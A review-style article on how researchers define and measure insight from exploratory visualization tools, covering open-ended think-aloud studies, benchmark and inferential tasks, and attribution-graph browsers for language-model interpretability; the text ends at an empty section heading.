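# Measuring insight gained from exploratory visualization tools

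## What counts as an insight, and what a graph browser shows

An exploratory visualization tool is a program that draws data as charts, maps or diagrams and lets a person filter, zoom and rearrange them. People use such tools to learn what data contains, often before they have specific questions about it. Biologists explore measurements of thousands of genes this way, companies explore sales records, and AI researchers have begun to explore diagrams of the steps inside a language model. Researchers in information visualization, the field that designs and tests these tools, commonly hold that the purpose of a visualization is insight. Since the mid-2000s, some have tried to measure insight directly by recording, counting and scoring what people notice as they explore.

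Insight from exploration is hard to measure because there is no predefined correct answer to check it against. In *The Value of Information Visualization*, Fekete, van Wijk and colleagues contrast exploration with document search, where an evaluator can hide a target, time the search and mark the result right or wrong. A person exploring data may have no question in mind, and exploring changes what the person wants to know. Fekete and colleagues add that someone with a precise question is often better served by a database query than by a picture. An evaluator who writes all the questions in advance is therefore testing the tool on the tasks where people need it least.

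Fekete and colleagues give a small example using a table of the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, with the share of residents who hold a college degree and the average income in each. A reader can find the richest state by scanning the income column. A scatterplot also shows that income rises with the share of graduates, and that Nevada and Utah sit away from the trend. A viewer can notice these outliers without having asked about them beforehand. Fekete and colleagues suggest Las Vegas as the likely reason for Nevada's position, drawing on knowledge from outside the table, and don't explain Utah's. Exploratory analysis is this cycle of looking, noticing something, wondering about it and looking again.

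A *benchmark task* is a question set in advance with one correct answer. Evaluators score responses by accuracy and time. Stasko (2014), in *Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations*, lists examples for a dataset of car models: which cars have the best mileage, what a Ford Taurus costs, and whether weight correlates with torque. Stasko grants that such questions show whether people can learn and read a display. But people can also answer them with a spreadsheet. Saraiya, North and Duca (2005), in *An Insight-Based Methodology for Evaluating Bioinformatics Visualizations*, had already objected that preset tasks must be simplistic and search-like to be scored definitively, and that the results hold only for the tasks tested.

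Their alternative was an *open-ended protocol*, a study session in which participants explore freely, without set questions, and report what they find. Participants *think aloud*, saying what they notice and think as they work. A *coder* (a person, or now sometimes a language model) then picks out the insights from the recording and scores them. This approach is called insight-based evaluation, and it needs a rule for what counts as an insight.

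### Rival definitions

Saraiya and colleagues, who were comparing five tools for gene data, defined an insight as a single observation that a participant makes about the data, or "a unit of discovery". A coder can apply this definition to a recording without guessing at anyone's state of mind, but it includes any remark about the data, even one as simple as "Gene A is high in experiment B". Saraiya and colleagues therefore had a biologist score each insight's importance from 1 to 5, with trivial observations scoring 1 or 2.

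A year later, one of the three proposed a much stricter definition. In *Toward measuring visualization insight*, North (2006) asked whether controlled experiments can measure insight at all, and described insight as complex, deep, qualitative, unexpected and relevant. The remark about gene A would lack most of these characteristics. According to *Entropy and Insight* (Holman, 2018), a thesis that North supervised, North regarded a larger set of benchmarks as only a temporary fix and wanted open-ended tasks drawn from the user's own field. *Characterizing the Quality of Insight by Interactions* (2020) points out that the five characteristics define insight without quantifying it, and returns to the scheme of Saraiya and colleagues for practical scoring.

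"Unexpected" is the most disputed of the five, and Stasko drops the requirement. For *What are Data Insights to Professional Visualization Users?* (2020), Law, Endert and Stasko interviewed 23 people who use commercial charting software at work. Seven described insights that broke with their expectations, and six described ones that confirmed a hunch. Two thought confirmation was more common. Nine said that an insight must be something one can act on, but these were mostly people who build dashboards and reports for decision-makers, and scientists might well answer differently.

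Chang, Ziemkiewicz and colleagues (2009), in *Defining Insight for Visual Analytics*, argued that the field was using "insight" to mean two different things. Cognitive scientists mean a sudden "aha", the moment when a person sees how to solve a problem, which Chang and colleagues call spontaneous insight. They study it with puzzles, such as finding the one word that goes with "boot", "summer" and "ground" (the answer is "camp"). About half the time, people who solve such puzzles report that the answer came suddenly, and brain recordings of these solutions show a sharp burst of activity in the right temporal lobe that is absent when people work out the answer step by step. Visualization researchers more often mean an advance in knowledge, which happens gradually and can be larger or smaller.

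Chang and colleagues propose that sudden and gradual insight support each other. A person needs relevant knowledge before they can suddenly reorganize it, and the reorganization then gives later learning a new structure. They sketch a hypothetical curve, not based on data, on which the chance of an "aha" stays near zero while a person knows little, climbs steeply as knowledge grows, and then levels off. They want to measure sudden insight with brain recordings and gradual insight with user studies of how much a person has learned.

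By the 2020s the definitions had multiplied enough to need a survey. Battle and Ottley (2023), in *What Exactly is an Insight?*, reviewed 41 papers and sorted their definitions into four groups:

- **Utterances.** An insight is whatever the participant reports, as in the 2005 definition. Experimenters can apply this easily, but they have to be there to hear each remark, and then have to validate it by hand.
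- **Data facts.** An insight is a statistical property such as a correlation, an outlier or a difference in averages. Software can find and check these by the thousand. It cannot tell which of them matter to anyone.
- **Hypotheses.** An insight is a claim that a person could go on to test, with data facts as the evidence for it. Battle and Ottley object that this still leaves out the person's experience and knowledge of the subject.
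- **Knowledge links.** An insight joins a finding in the data to something the person knows from elsewhere, as when someone connects Nevada's position on the chart with Las Vegas.

Battle and Ottley consider knowledge links the most comprehensive of these, and build on the idea in a companion paper, *What Do We Mean When We Say "Insight"?* (2023). In their example, crime records can show whether reported crime is rising in a city, but explaining why requires knowledge from outside the records. They also concede that the definition is hard to use in practice. Most tools that follow it store the outside knowledge as free-text notes, which are harder to score than a correlation.

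### One session under each definition

The result of a study depends on how insight is defined. In a hypothetical session with Stasko's car data, for example, a participant thinking aloud makes six remarks. The first is that one small hatchback has the best mileage. The second is that American cars have more horsepower on average than Japanese cars, and the third is that heavier cars get fewer miles to the gallon. The fourth is that perhaps price follows horsepower only among the American cars, which would need checking. The fifth is that the small Japanese engines make sense because fuel costs more in Japan. Then, after a silence, the participant says, "Oh, it was weight all along", having seen that American and Japanese cars of equal weight get much the same mileage.

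| What an insight is | Count for this session | What a tool builder would optimize |
|---|---|---|
| An utterance (Saraiya and colleagues) | 6, every remark | How much people notice and report |
| A data fact | 4: best mileage, horsepower by country, weight against mileage, the equal-weight comparison | Automatic searches for correlations and outliers |
| A hypothesis | 1, the conjecture about price | The number of testable conjectures people form |
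| A knowledge link | 1, the remark about fuel prices | Notes and records that tie findings to what the user knows |
| Complex, deep, qualitative, unexpected and relevant (North) | 1 at most, the equal-weight comparison | Long work on many variables by people who know the subject |
| A sudden "aha" (Chang and colleagues) | 1, if the "oh" marks a real one | Undisturbed, playful exploration |
| Knowledge built up (Chang and colleagues) | No count; the evaluator compares what the person knew before and after | Steady learning over the session |

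A coder could dispute some of these entries. For instance, the remark about fuel prices is arguably also a hypothesis. But the spread from six to one does not depend on the close calls, and it matters when comparing two tools. A version of the software that displayed the average horsepower for every country would probably lead users to produce more utterances and more data facts, but might not raise the count in any other row. Unless stated otherwise, "insight" from here on means a single reported observation, as in the 2005 definition, because most studies that count insights use that definition or a similar one.

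### Attribution graphs and graph browsers

Interpretability researchers, who study how AI models arrive at their outputs, now face the same measurement problem with a newer kind of diagram. An *attribution graph* shows the estimated causal influence between a model's internal features as it produces one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method that many later tools follow. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token by passing numbers through many layers of simple units called neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated concepts. Ameisen and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, therefore trained a second network to imitate part of each layer using units they call features. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any moment,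 and many correspond to something a person can name.

Each graph covers one prompt and one output token. The nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the candidate output tokens, and "error" nodes that represent what the imitation failed to reproduce. Each edge has a value for the direct effect of one node on another, which is the activation of the source multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to another feature has a weight of 0.5, the edge's value is 1.5. The values of a feature's incoming edges add up to the total input that determines how active it becomes.

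Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented acronym. They gave a model the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and it completed the acronym with "DAG". In the graph, three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and meet at features that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts through attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information from one position in the text to another. Their method holds attention fixed, so the graph doesn't show why information moved where it did.

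A complete graph is too big to read. Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Researchers therefore prune the graph with an algorithm that keeps only the nodes and edges with the most direct or indirect influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, pruning removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the behavior that the graph explains by about 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Pruned graphs of other kinds of model are similar in size. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for an image generator, reports medians of 310 nodes for one group of graphs and 493 for another. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLT-Forge* that part of this size is repetition, because similar features appear in layer after layer as separate nodes for one concept.

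A *graph browser* is an interactive tool for exploring, filtering and grouping the nodes of such a graph. Anthropic (2025) released its method as open-source code in May 2025, along with a browser on the public site Neuronpedia. A reader typically starts at the output and follows strong edges backwards. Selecting a node shows the passages of text that activate that feature most strongly, and the reader guesses from them what the feature represents. The reader then groups similar features into named *supernodes* until the graph is small enough to describe in a few sentences. The software behind the browser also supports an *intervention test*, described on PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, in which a user sets a feature to any value and checks whether the model's output changes as the graph predicts.

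In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) prompted Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer is Austin, and a reader of the attribution graph hopes to find the unstated middle step, Texas. After heavy pruning, the graph had 42 features. Pruning this severe leaves roughly 40 to 80 nodes on prompts of this type, while a looser setting, which they used on a different set of graphs, left about 585. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating a graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours.

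To reduce that effort, several teams have automated the grouping. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds its graphs from a model's own neurons instead of learned features, then clusters the nodes and describes each cluster automatically. Patel and colleagues gave a language model written descriptions of the features and asked it to form the supernodes. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, it produced a supernode for the middle step 97 times. In two of the three failures, the relevant feature was in the graph but the language model missed it. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature, so a reader could not have found it there with any browser. When Patel and colleagues intervened on the supernodes they recovered, suppressing the middle step made the correct answer less probable, and doubling it made the answer more probable.

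The Dallas prompt is close to a benchmark task, since everyone knows what the graph should contain. Patel and colleagues also tried open exploration. They annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model rate how interesting each one was, reviewed the top ten by hand and judged two of them interesting. In one, the model continued the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Many river-related features were active, although the text does not mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River".

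The presence of river features is a reported observation and a data fact about the graph. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model had already settled on a river before it wrote "Fork". This is a hypothesis about the model, and they describe the whole technique as a way to generate hypotheses. The gap between observation and hypothesis is wider here than it would be with a table of cars. The graph describes the imitation network while the claim concerns the original, so a reader can describe the graph accurately and still be wrong about the model. Run on its own, the largest imitation that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of a varied set of prompts. They add the error nodes to make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but they warn that matching outputs do not guarantee matching mechanisms.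 When they altered features inside the original models, the effects generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

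## Open-ended laboratory studies that count insights

Saraiya and colleagues developed their method to help biologists choose among the many programs for viewing data from microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In a pilot with five people, participants made so many remarks so quickly that the researchers decided to videotape the main study. The researchers also dropped a practice table of ten invented genes because it tired participants out before they reached the real data. Others later adapted the method to flight records, intelligence reports and hospital data.

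### The procedure

In the main study each participant used one tool on one dataset, and a session went as follows:

1. The researchers explained where the data came from and gave a 15-minute tutorial on the tool.
2. The participant listed the questions they would normally ask about such data.
3. The participant explored freely, thinking aloud, until they expected no further insight. They could ask for help if they did not understand a feature.
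4. Every 10 to 15 minutes, the participant estimated what percentage of the total potential insight they had gained so far.
5. At the end, the participant commented on the tool.
6. The researchers later coded the insights from the video.

The tutorial was short because biologists often learn a new tool from a colleague in much the same way, and they tend to abandon tools that do not work for them early on.

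The scoring scheme has eight parts:

- Observation: the finding itself. The coder counts each participant's distinct findings, so repeating one adds nothing.
- Time: how long the participant took to reach the insight, leaving out the training.
- Domain value: the 1-to-5 score for importance, from a biologist who knows the data. Above the trivial observations at 1 or 2, insights about a particular process get 3, and insights that confirm, refute or create a hypothesis get 4 or 5.
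- Hypotheses: whether the insight led the participant to a new biological hypothesis and a direction for research.
- Directed or unexpected: a directed insight answers a question that the participant wanted to explore from the start. An unexpected one does not.
- Correctness: whether the participant read the display properly. A biologist and a visualization expert judge this together.
- Breadth or depth: a breadth insight describes a general trend, while a depth insight is focused and detailed, such as noticing that one gene repeats another's ups and downs a little later.
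- Category: overview, patterns, groups or details. The researchers drew up these four after looking at the pilot results.

In a hypothetical example of the scoring, a transport planner uses a map and a chart of trips by hour to explore a year of records from a city's bicycle-hire scheme. Before starting, she writes down two questions: when is demand highest, and which stations run out of bicycles?

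| Minute | Remark | Domain value | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | "This slider must change the month." | None | Not an insight, since it is about the tool |
| 6 | "Trips peak at eight in the morning and again at half past five." | 2 | Directed, correct, breadth, overview |
| 10 | "The station by the railway is empty by nine every weekday." | 3 | Directed, correct, depth, details |
| 13 | "The harbor stations are the busiest in the city." | 2 | Unexpected, incorrect (she read the color scale backwards), breadth, patterns |
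| 18 | "Bicycles leave the hill stations every morning and don't come back. Maybe people ride down and take the bus home." | 5 | Unexpected, correct about the bicycles, hypothesis, depth, patterns |
| 23 | "So, two peaks, morning and evening." | None | A repeat |

The participant stops at minute 25 with four insights, a total value of 12, one hypothesis and one error. Her first insight came at minute 6. The total includes two points for her error, a misreading, because Saraiya and colleagues define total value as the sum of the values of all insights. A second coder might split her remark at minute 18 into an observation and a conjecture, which would raise the count to five.

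### Five tools for gene data

Thirty volunteers from a university took part, all with at least a bachelor's degree in a biological field. Ten were senior researchers, eleven were technicians or graduate students, and nine wrote microarray software. None of the volunteers had used their assigned tool before. Six people used each tool, two on each of three datasets. The first dataset covered 1,060 genes at five time points in cells infected with influenza, the second 861 genes across three influenza strains, and the third 170 genes in 48 lupus patients and 42 healthy people.

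Three of the tools were free research programs. Clusterview draws the data as a heat map, a grid in which color shows each gene's activity. TimeSearcher draws each gene as a line and lets users select lines by placing boxes over them. Hierarchical Clustering Explorer (HCE) rearranges the heat map so that similar genes and similar samples sit side by side. The other two, Spotfire and GeneSpring, were commercial packages with many types of chart. Saraiya et al., in *An Evaluation of Microarray Visualization Tools for Biological Insight*, a draft of the same study, print the figures behind the published bar charts:

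| Tool | Insights | Total value | Minutes to first insight | Minutes in total | Hypotheses | Unexpected | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterview | 18 | 48 | 4.6 | 28 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| TimeSearcher | 21 | 51 | 7 | 38 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| HCE | 14 | 34 | 14 | 35 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Spotfire | 25 | 66 | 8 | 44 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GeneSpring | 20 | 40 | 16 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The times are averages per person, and the other columns are totals for six people. The draft's breakdown by category gives slightly different insight counts for three of the tools, but Spotfire has 25 in both.

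Spotfire led on both the number and the total value of insights, and Saraiya and colleagues judged it the best tool overall, but in total value only its lead over GeneSpring was statistically significant. Its insights averaged 2.6 points each, close to the averages of 2.7 for Clusterview and 2.4 for TimeSearcher. Participants also decided when to stop. Spotfire users worked for 44 minutes on average and Clusterview users for 28, so Clusterview produced slightly more value per minute. Saraiya and colleagues describe Clusterview as quick to yield insights, but only up to a limit.

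The GeneSpring results show that a tool's features predict little about the insight its users gain. Participants had listed 31 distinct questions, and with suitable data GeneSpring could have addressed all of them and Clusterview only 11. Yet GeneSpring users took the longest to reach a first insight and formed no hypotheses. Two of the six spent 45 minutes trying to get familiar with the program and then gave up.

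HCE's results depended heavily on the dataset. It was the best of the five tools on the three virus strains, and all five of its unexpected insights came from that dataset. Its users found little in the other two. HCE reorders columns by similarity, which scrambles a sequence of time points and mixes patients with healthy people. Users could turn the reordering off, but the tutorial did not cover this, and none of the four people who needed the option looked for it. Both incorrect insights in the study came from this group, after the researchers prompted them to report something. TimeSearcher's results also varied, with more than twice as many insights on the time series as on either of the other datasets. If Saraiya and colleagues had tested only one dataset, they could have ranked the tools quite differently, and someone who tests a graph browser on a single family of prompts runs the same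 risk.

The 30 participants together produced about 100 insights and seven hypotheses. One hypothesis came from a participant who saw a regular cycle in part of the time series, searched for genes that behaved the same way earlier, found none, and proposed several explanations involving the immune system. He said he would want to run follow-up experiments. Seven hypotheses are far too few to rank the tools by, though hypotheses are arguably what a biologist cares about most. With two people per tool and dataset, one unusually keen participant could also change a result. Saraiya and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reading the results as general tendencies.

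### What participants thought they had learned

Users' periodic estimates of their own insight did not always match the insight counts. On the time series data, Spotfire users thought they had gained 73 percent of the potential insight and TimeSearcher users 53 percent, although the two groups were nearly equal in the number and value of their insights. On the lupus data, Spotfire and Clusterview users gained equivalent insight, but Spotfire users felt they had learned much more. The estimates of Spotfire and GeneSpring users also kept rising after they stopped reporting new insights.

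Saraiya and colleagues think seeing the data in several kinds of chart reassured Spotfire users that they had missed nothing. Clusterview users, who had little more than a heat map, suspected that they were missing something.

In the same paper, Saraiya and colleagues suggest that users may be "fairly accurate in their assessment", because the tools' average self-estimates resembled their total domain value. That resemblance is between averages for five tools, and it can hold overall but fail for a particular pair. Someone choosing between Spotfire and TimeSearcher for a time series would have seen a 20-point gap in perceived learning but almost none in insight. Novices also felt they had learned more than other participants, and software developers felt they had learned less, but the groups did not differ detectably in what they found.

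The late rise in confidence may be justified, because someone who checks a pattern in a second chart has better grounds for believing it, and a count of distinct observations doesn't include such checks. But nobody knows the "total potential insight" in a dataset, so we can't judge whether these estimates are right. The results do suggest that adding views to a tool may increase people's sense of understanding without increasing what they find.

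### Limits that the researchers stated

Saraiya and colleagues list three major limitations. Sessions typically lasted less than two hours, whereas biologists analyze their data for days, weeks or months. Participants had no stake in the data and knew only the background the researchers gave them. They were also new to their tools. Most insights were of the breadth type, so the researchers abandoned the comparison of breadth with depth.

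The researchers were surprised that experienced biologists did no better than novices. They attributed this to the tools, which did not connect patterns in the numbers to what is known about the genes. The unfamiliar data could explain the result equally well, since an expert on other genes would have little relevant knowledge to use. The researchers had the impression that motivation mattered more than background.

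The method also takes a lot of work. Researchers have to review hours of video, and to score the domain value of insights they need a biologist, who then can't take part in the study. Saraiya and colleagues still consider benchmark tasks useful for detailed tests of specific operations. They also called for studies that follow scientists for months as they analyze their own data, and published one the following year.

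### Adding half a second of delay

Liu and Heer (2014), in *The Effects of Interactive Latency on Exploratory Visual Analysis*, used the method to test one property of a tool instead of comparing whole products. They made a second version of a fast visualization program, adding a 500-millisecond delay each time a user highlighted, selected, panned or zoomed. They first tried a one-second delay, but pilot participants found the program unusable.

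Liu and Heer had sixteen people with experience in data analysis explore two datasets for up to 30 minutes each. One held 4.5 million check-ins from a location-sharing app, and the other held 140 million records of US domestic flights. Each participant worked with a delay on one dataset but not the other, and Liu and Heer varied the order. They did not mention the delay until the end.

Liu and Heer also changed the coding. One participant said that many new airlines emerged around 2003, while another listed four airlines with the year each had started. A simple count gives the second person four times the credit, although the first had drawn the general conclusion. After comparing remarks like these, Liu and Heer thought it seemed wrong to count every insight equally, so they split the transcripts into single propositions and sorted these into seven categories. The categories are observations,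 which can come from one state of the display; generalizations, which combine several states; hypotheses; questions; recalled knowledge; comments on the interface; and "simulation", in which a person imagines a different chart. They divided the counts by session length, which removes the advantage of staying longer, and did not score quality.

With an added half-second delay, people made observations, generalizations and hypotheses at lower rates, but asked questions at a similar rate. They also saw less of the data, although their sessions were no shorter. The drop was mainly in remarks that drew on several charts at once. To connect charts, a user moves the pointer over part of one and watches the matching records light up in the others. This normally took 20 milliseconds, so the delay made it 26 times slower, and people did it less often. Zooming already took a full second, and the delay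 had no clear effect on how often people zoomed.

Six of the 16 users reported no difference in responsiveness between the sessions, and 15 thought the delay had not influenced them. Interviews alone would have missed the effect that coding the transcripts revealed.

Liu and Heer also report that people who started with the delay made fewer observations and generalizations per minute in their second session, which had no delay. If that is right, letting each participant try both versions of a tool is risky, because the first version affects how they use the second. But the evidence is weak. Eight people had the delay first and eight had it second, so the same pattern would appear if the first eight happened to talk less.

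Liu and Heer did not require participants to check whether their findings were true, and did not score the findings for correctness. Their results therefore show that a faster tool led people to say more about the data, but not whether more of what they said was right.

### Written reports in place of thinking aloud

Kwon, Javed and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluating the Role of Time in Investigative Analysis of Document Collections*, scored correctness by using material with a known answer. They gave 12 engineering students an hour to find a terrorist plot hidden in 50 fictional intelligence reports. All had a diagram linking people, places and organizations that appeared in the same documents, and six also had a timeline.

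Whenever the students learned something significant, they clicked a button and typed a short report instead of thinking aloud. The software saved each report with the time and a screenshot. Kwon and colleagues wanted a method that took less work than coding video, though they admit that writing reports may have changed how the students worked. Two of the researchers scored the reports against five main plot points, each worth up to one point. Their agreement before discussion was moderate.

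On the main outcome, the students with the timeline averaged 1.11 and those without it averaged 1.44, a difference that is not statistically significant. Individual scores ranged from 0.20 to 2.42.

Kwon and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based on how the students worked, that the timeline helped people find the correct solution more easily. Students without the timeline began with a few names and added more, and had an average of 25 names and places on screen at their first report. Students with the timeline mostly began with nearly everything and removed what seemed irrelevant, and they averaged 107. This difference in the number of names and places was the only statistically significant one in the summary measures, apart from those that followed directly from having the timeline. The timeline group also correctly spotted nine cases of one person using two names, compared with five in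 the other group. Three students without the timeline made mistakes about aliases, while nobody in the timeline group did.

One student with the timeline correctly ruled out parts of the story in ten reports, but these earned no points because Kwon and colleagues could not decide how many points a correct elimination should earn. Ruling out false leads is a large part of an investigation, so the score may undervalue a tool that helps with it. But the evidence for the timeline comes from patterns that the researchers picked out afterwards among 12 people who worked in very different ways. This evidence is a reason to run a larger study that scores eliminations from the start.

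### More views and more insights

Results from the 2005 study had hinted that extra views raise confidence. *An Empirical Study on the Relationship Between the Number of Coordinated Views* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) looked at the effect of views more directly. The researchers gave 29 students a tool with a button that copied any chart in one click, and 15 students the same tool without the button. All 44 used a dataset of cars to answer five questions with fixed answers, so they were not exploring freely. The researchers counted insights from what the students said while solving the questions.

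Students with the button created an average of 17.3 views, compared with 10.5 for students without it. They also answered more questions correctly (75 percent compared with 61 percent) in about the same total time, and produced more insights each (31.6 compared with 19.0). The insight figures cover only 26 of the students because the rest said too little or mumbled.

The gap in insights depends on a broad definition of insight. Oh and colleagues counted five kinds of remark: observations, hypotheses, questions, goals and comments. A student's plan for the next step counted, and so did "There is probably an easier way, but I solved it in a difficult way." Goals and comments account for about half the gap between the groups. Observations about the data, which are closest to what Saraiya and colleagues counted, came to 13.8 with the button and 11.1 without, a difference that is not statistically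 significant. Students with the button formed more hypotheses, 2.0 against 0.4. The button therefore probably changed how students approached the problems, but there is much less evidence that it showed them more of the data.

Students who created more views also reported more insights, with a correlation of 0.67. Oh and colleagues point out that this does not show that views produce insights, because the students chose how many views to make. A talkative or diligent student might both create more views and report more insights.

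The two groups were almost equally confident, averaging 6.0 out of 7 with the button and 5.9 without, despite the difference in accuracy. Oh and colleagues suspect that the students without the button were overconfident. In the 2005 study, confidence had differed between groups with similar insight. Asking people how sure they felt would not have revealed which group had done better in either study.

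### A current protocol for hospital data

Assor and Fekete (2025), in *Understanding Expert Exploration in EHR Visualization Tools*, apply the method to ParcoursVis, a program that combines the records of millions of patients into one diagram of their routes through care. One version shows how patients move between the zones of emergency departments in Paris. Assor and Fekete object that earlier studies report how many insights people had but rarely the insights themselves, so a hospital cannot judge whether any were useful. In an earlier usability study of ParcoursVis, for example, participants noticed that patients stayed much longer than intended in short-stay rooms, a finding that a manager could act on.

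They plan to recruit five to ten emergency physicians and nurses. In the first session, each participant has 20 minutes of guided practice, then explores freely for 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Afterwards, the participant and the experimenter review and reword the findings together, which should make coding easier but also lets the experimenter influence what counts as an insight. The participant then rates each finding for confidence, for domain value on the 1-to-5 scale, and for actionability, or how far it could lead to a concrete decision.

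In a second, remote session, two senior emergency physicians from outside the study assess a pooled, anonymous list of all the insights, including whether each is correct. The participants rate the same list separately. Because the protocol collects confidence and correctness for each insight, an evaluator could check whether the insights people felt surest of were more often correct, which the single percentage in the 2005 study did not allow.

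So far Assor and Fekete have reported only a pilot of the first session, with two physicians and data from 476,109 visits to three hospitals. It produced few insights. Both physicians had difficulty because the data lacked context. For example, a patient in the "Waiting Area" could be waiting for any of several procedures. The hospitals also used the same zone names in different ways. Moving straight from the tutorial to free exploration was too abrupt, so Assor and Fekete now plan to hold the two parts days or weeks apart. As of June 2026, the project page, *ParcoursVis*, listed no later publication on this study, and the full results do not appear to be out.

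## Tasks with fixed answers, and studies that used both methods

Benchmark-task experiments are quicker to score than open-ended sessions because they need only a set of questions, an answer key and a clock. The introduction to *BELIV '10* (2010), the proceedings of a workshop on new ways to evaluate visualizations, still called controlled experiments and measures of time and error the "workhorse" of evaluation.

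### How a benchmark-task experiment works

The researcher prepares two or more displays of the same data, ideally differing in one respect, and writes questions that each have one right answer. Participants practice first, then answer the questions while software records each answer and the time it took. If everyone uses every display, the researcher varies the order, because people get faster with practice, which would favor a display that always came last. The analysis compares the share of right answers and the average time. Researchers sometimes leave out the times for wrong answers, since a quick wrong answer doesn't show that a display works well. They typically analyze the logarithm of the times so that a few very slow answers don't dominate the average.

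Experiments with fixed-answer tasks are precise because every participant attempts the same tasks. One person can answer many short questions in an hour, and averaging over them reduces the effect of luck. Scoring takes little judgment once the answer key exists, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment with the same questions. In an open-ended study, two people may spend their hour on different parts of the data, and a coder then has to decide how their remarks compare.

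Biologists draw the interactions between molecules in a cell as a graph, and often have measurements for each molecule at several points in time. A designer can color the nodes by their values at one time point and add a slider for moving through time, or put a small chart of all the time points inside each node. Saraiya, Lee and North (2005), in *Visualization of graphs with associated timeseries data*, ranked such options by people's speed and accuracy on preset tasks. Coloring the nodes by one time point seemed to give more accurate answers about a single moment or a comparison between two. The small charts seemed to make people faster and more accurate at finding outliers, nodes that behaved differently from the rest over the whole period. For questions about how the nodes connect, a single view worked better than several.

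Saraiya's dissertation, *Insight-Based Studies for Pathway and Microarray Visualization Tools*, describes a study with a third option, a miniature copy of the whole graph for each time point. The copies helped people see overall changes and pick out interesting time points. The charts inside the nodes were better for outliers and for questions about a single node. An evaluator who had asked only about outliers would have recommended the charts and missed the copies' advantage for seeing overall change.

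### Whether the questions have to be simple

According to *Inferential Tasks as an Evaluation Technique for Visualization* (Suh, Mosca and colleagues, 2022), North proposed in 2006 that experiments drop simple tasks altogether and use complex benchmark tasks and open-ended protocols instead. This went further than the earlier objection that preset tasks have to be simple and search-like.

One argument for simple tasks is that they help to isolate causes, though the isolation comes mostly from changing one thing at a time. Spotfire and GeneSpring differ in so many ways that the 2005 gene study could not show which differences mattered. The graph study found that the number of attributes displayed on the nodes affected accuracy and the number of views affected speed, which a designer can act on. An open-ended study can also change one thing at a time, as Liu and Heer did when they added half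 a second of delay. Fixed questions mainly help by removing the variation that arises when people pursue different interests, which makes a small difference between displays easier to detect.

Tasks with fixed answers can also be too easy to show differences between tools. Bautista and Carenini (2008), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Interactive Visualizations for Preferential Choice*, tested two versions of a program that helps people choose between options such as hotels by weighing price, location and other factors. Ten students used a vertical layout and ten used a horizontal one. Overall, they got 97.4 percent of the answers right, which left little room for accuracy to differ between the versions. The students with the vertical layout took about 30 percent less time, but this difference was not statistically significant.

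Bautista and Carenini then counted tasks and found that the vertical version did better on eight of nine. If the versions were equally good and the nine results were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. But the results were not independent, because the same ten people did all nine tasks with each version. A group of slightly quicker students could have done better on most of the tasks. Bautista and Carenini conclude that the vertical version appears more effective, which is plausible, but the count supports this less than it seems to.

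The other reply to North is that evaluators can write harder questions and still have an answer key.

### Inferential tasks

Suh and colleagues propose a middle way called an inferential task. The participant looks at one example of a pattern, works out what characterizes it, and finds another example elsewhere in the data. The idea builds on earlier experiments that used such tasks but gave no guidelines for designing them.

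Suh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chart of monthly sales. The prompt asks the participant to plot sweatshirt sales for 2016, observe how they change over the year, and find another item whose sales behave similarly. There are four stages:

1. The participant makes the sweatshirt chart, which tests whether they can operate the tool.
2. They decide what is distinctive about it. They might notice that sales jump at the end of the year, that October is out of line with the rest of the fall, or that sales go down and then up.
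3. They plot other items and look for the same characteristic.
4. They compare the best candidate with the sweatshirt chart. They can then accept it, keep searching, or go back and choose a different characteristic.

The second stage is hard to score. Suppose glove sales also jump at the end of the year but are flat until then. Glove sales would match the first description of the sweatshirt chart but not the third, so a participant could reason well and still be marked wrong. The researcher can prevent this by naming the pattern in the prompt, for example asking for a "quadratic trend", but Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this brings the task closer to a simple search. They also suggest asking participants to report the characteristic before they go on, because otherwise someone may find two similar charts and only then decide what they had been looking for.

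Suh and colleagues tried the method on two chart-making tools, Voyager 2 and Polestar, with online participants and a dataset of movies. Voyager 2, unlike Polestar, recommends charts to the user. In the first task, participants looked at how a movie's number of votes relates to its rating, and searched for another variable with a similar relationship to the rating. This task had up to six combinations to explore and two right answers. The second task had up to 30 combinations and one right answer. Voyager 2 users were more accurate on the first task and faster on both.

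Accuracy was low overall, especially on the second task. Someone guessing at random would be right about one time in three on the first task and one time in thirty on the second, so chance accounts for some of the gap between the tasks. Suh and colleagues could not tell at which stage people went wrong. A participant who picked the wrong variable might have misread the first chart, or read it correctly and given up the search too early. Records of participants' clicks would help with this.

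In an inferential task, participants have to work out which property matters, as they would in real exploration. But unlike people exploring their own data, they know that a matching chart exists and that they should look for it. Suh and colleagues recommend the method as a complement to simple tasks and open-ended sessions, but do not establish when it becomes as useful as an open-ended evaluation.

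### The same displays under both methods

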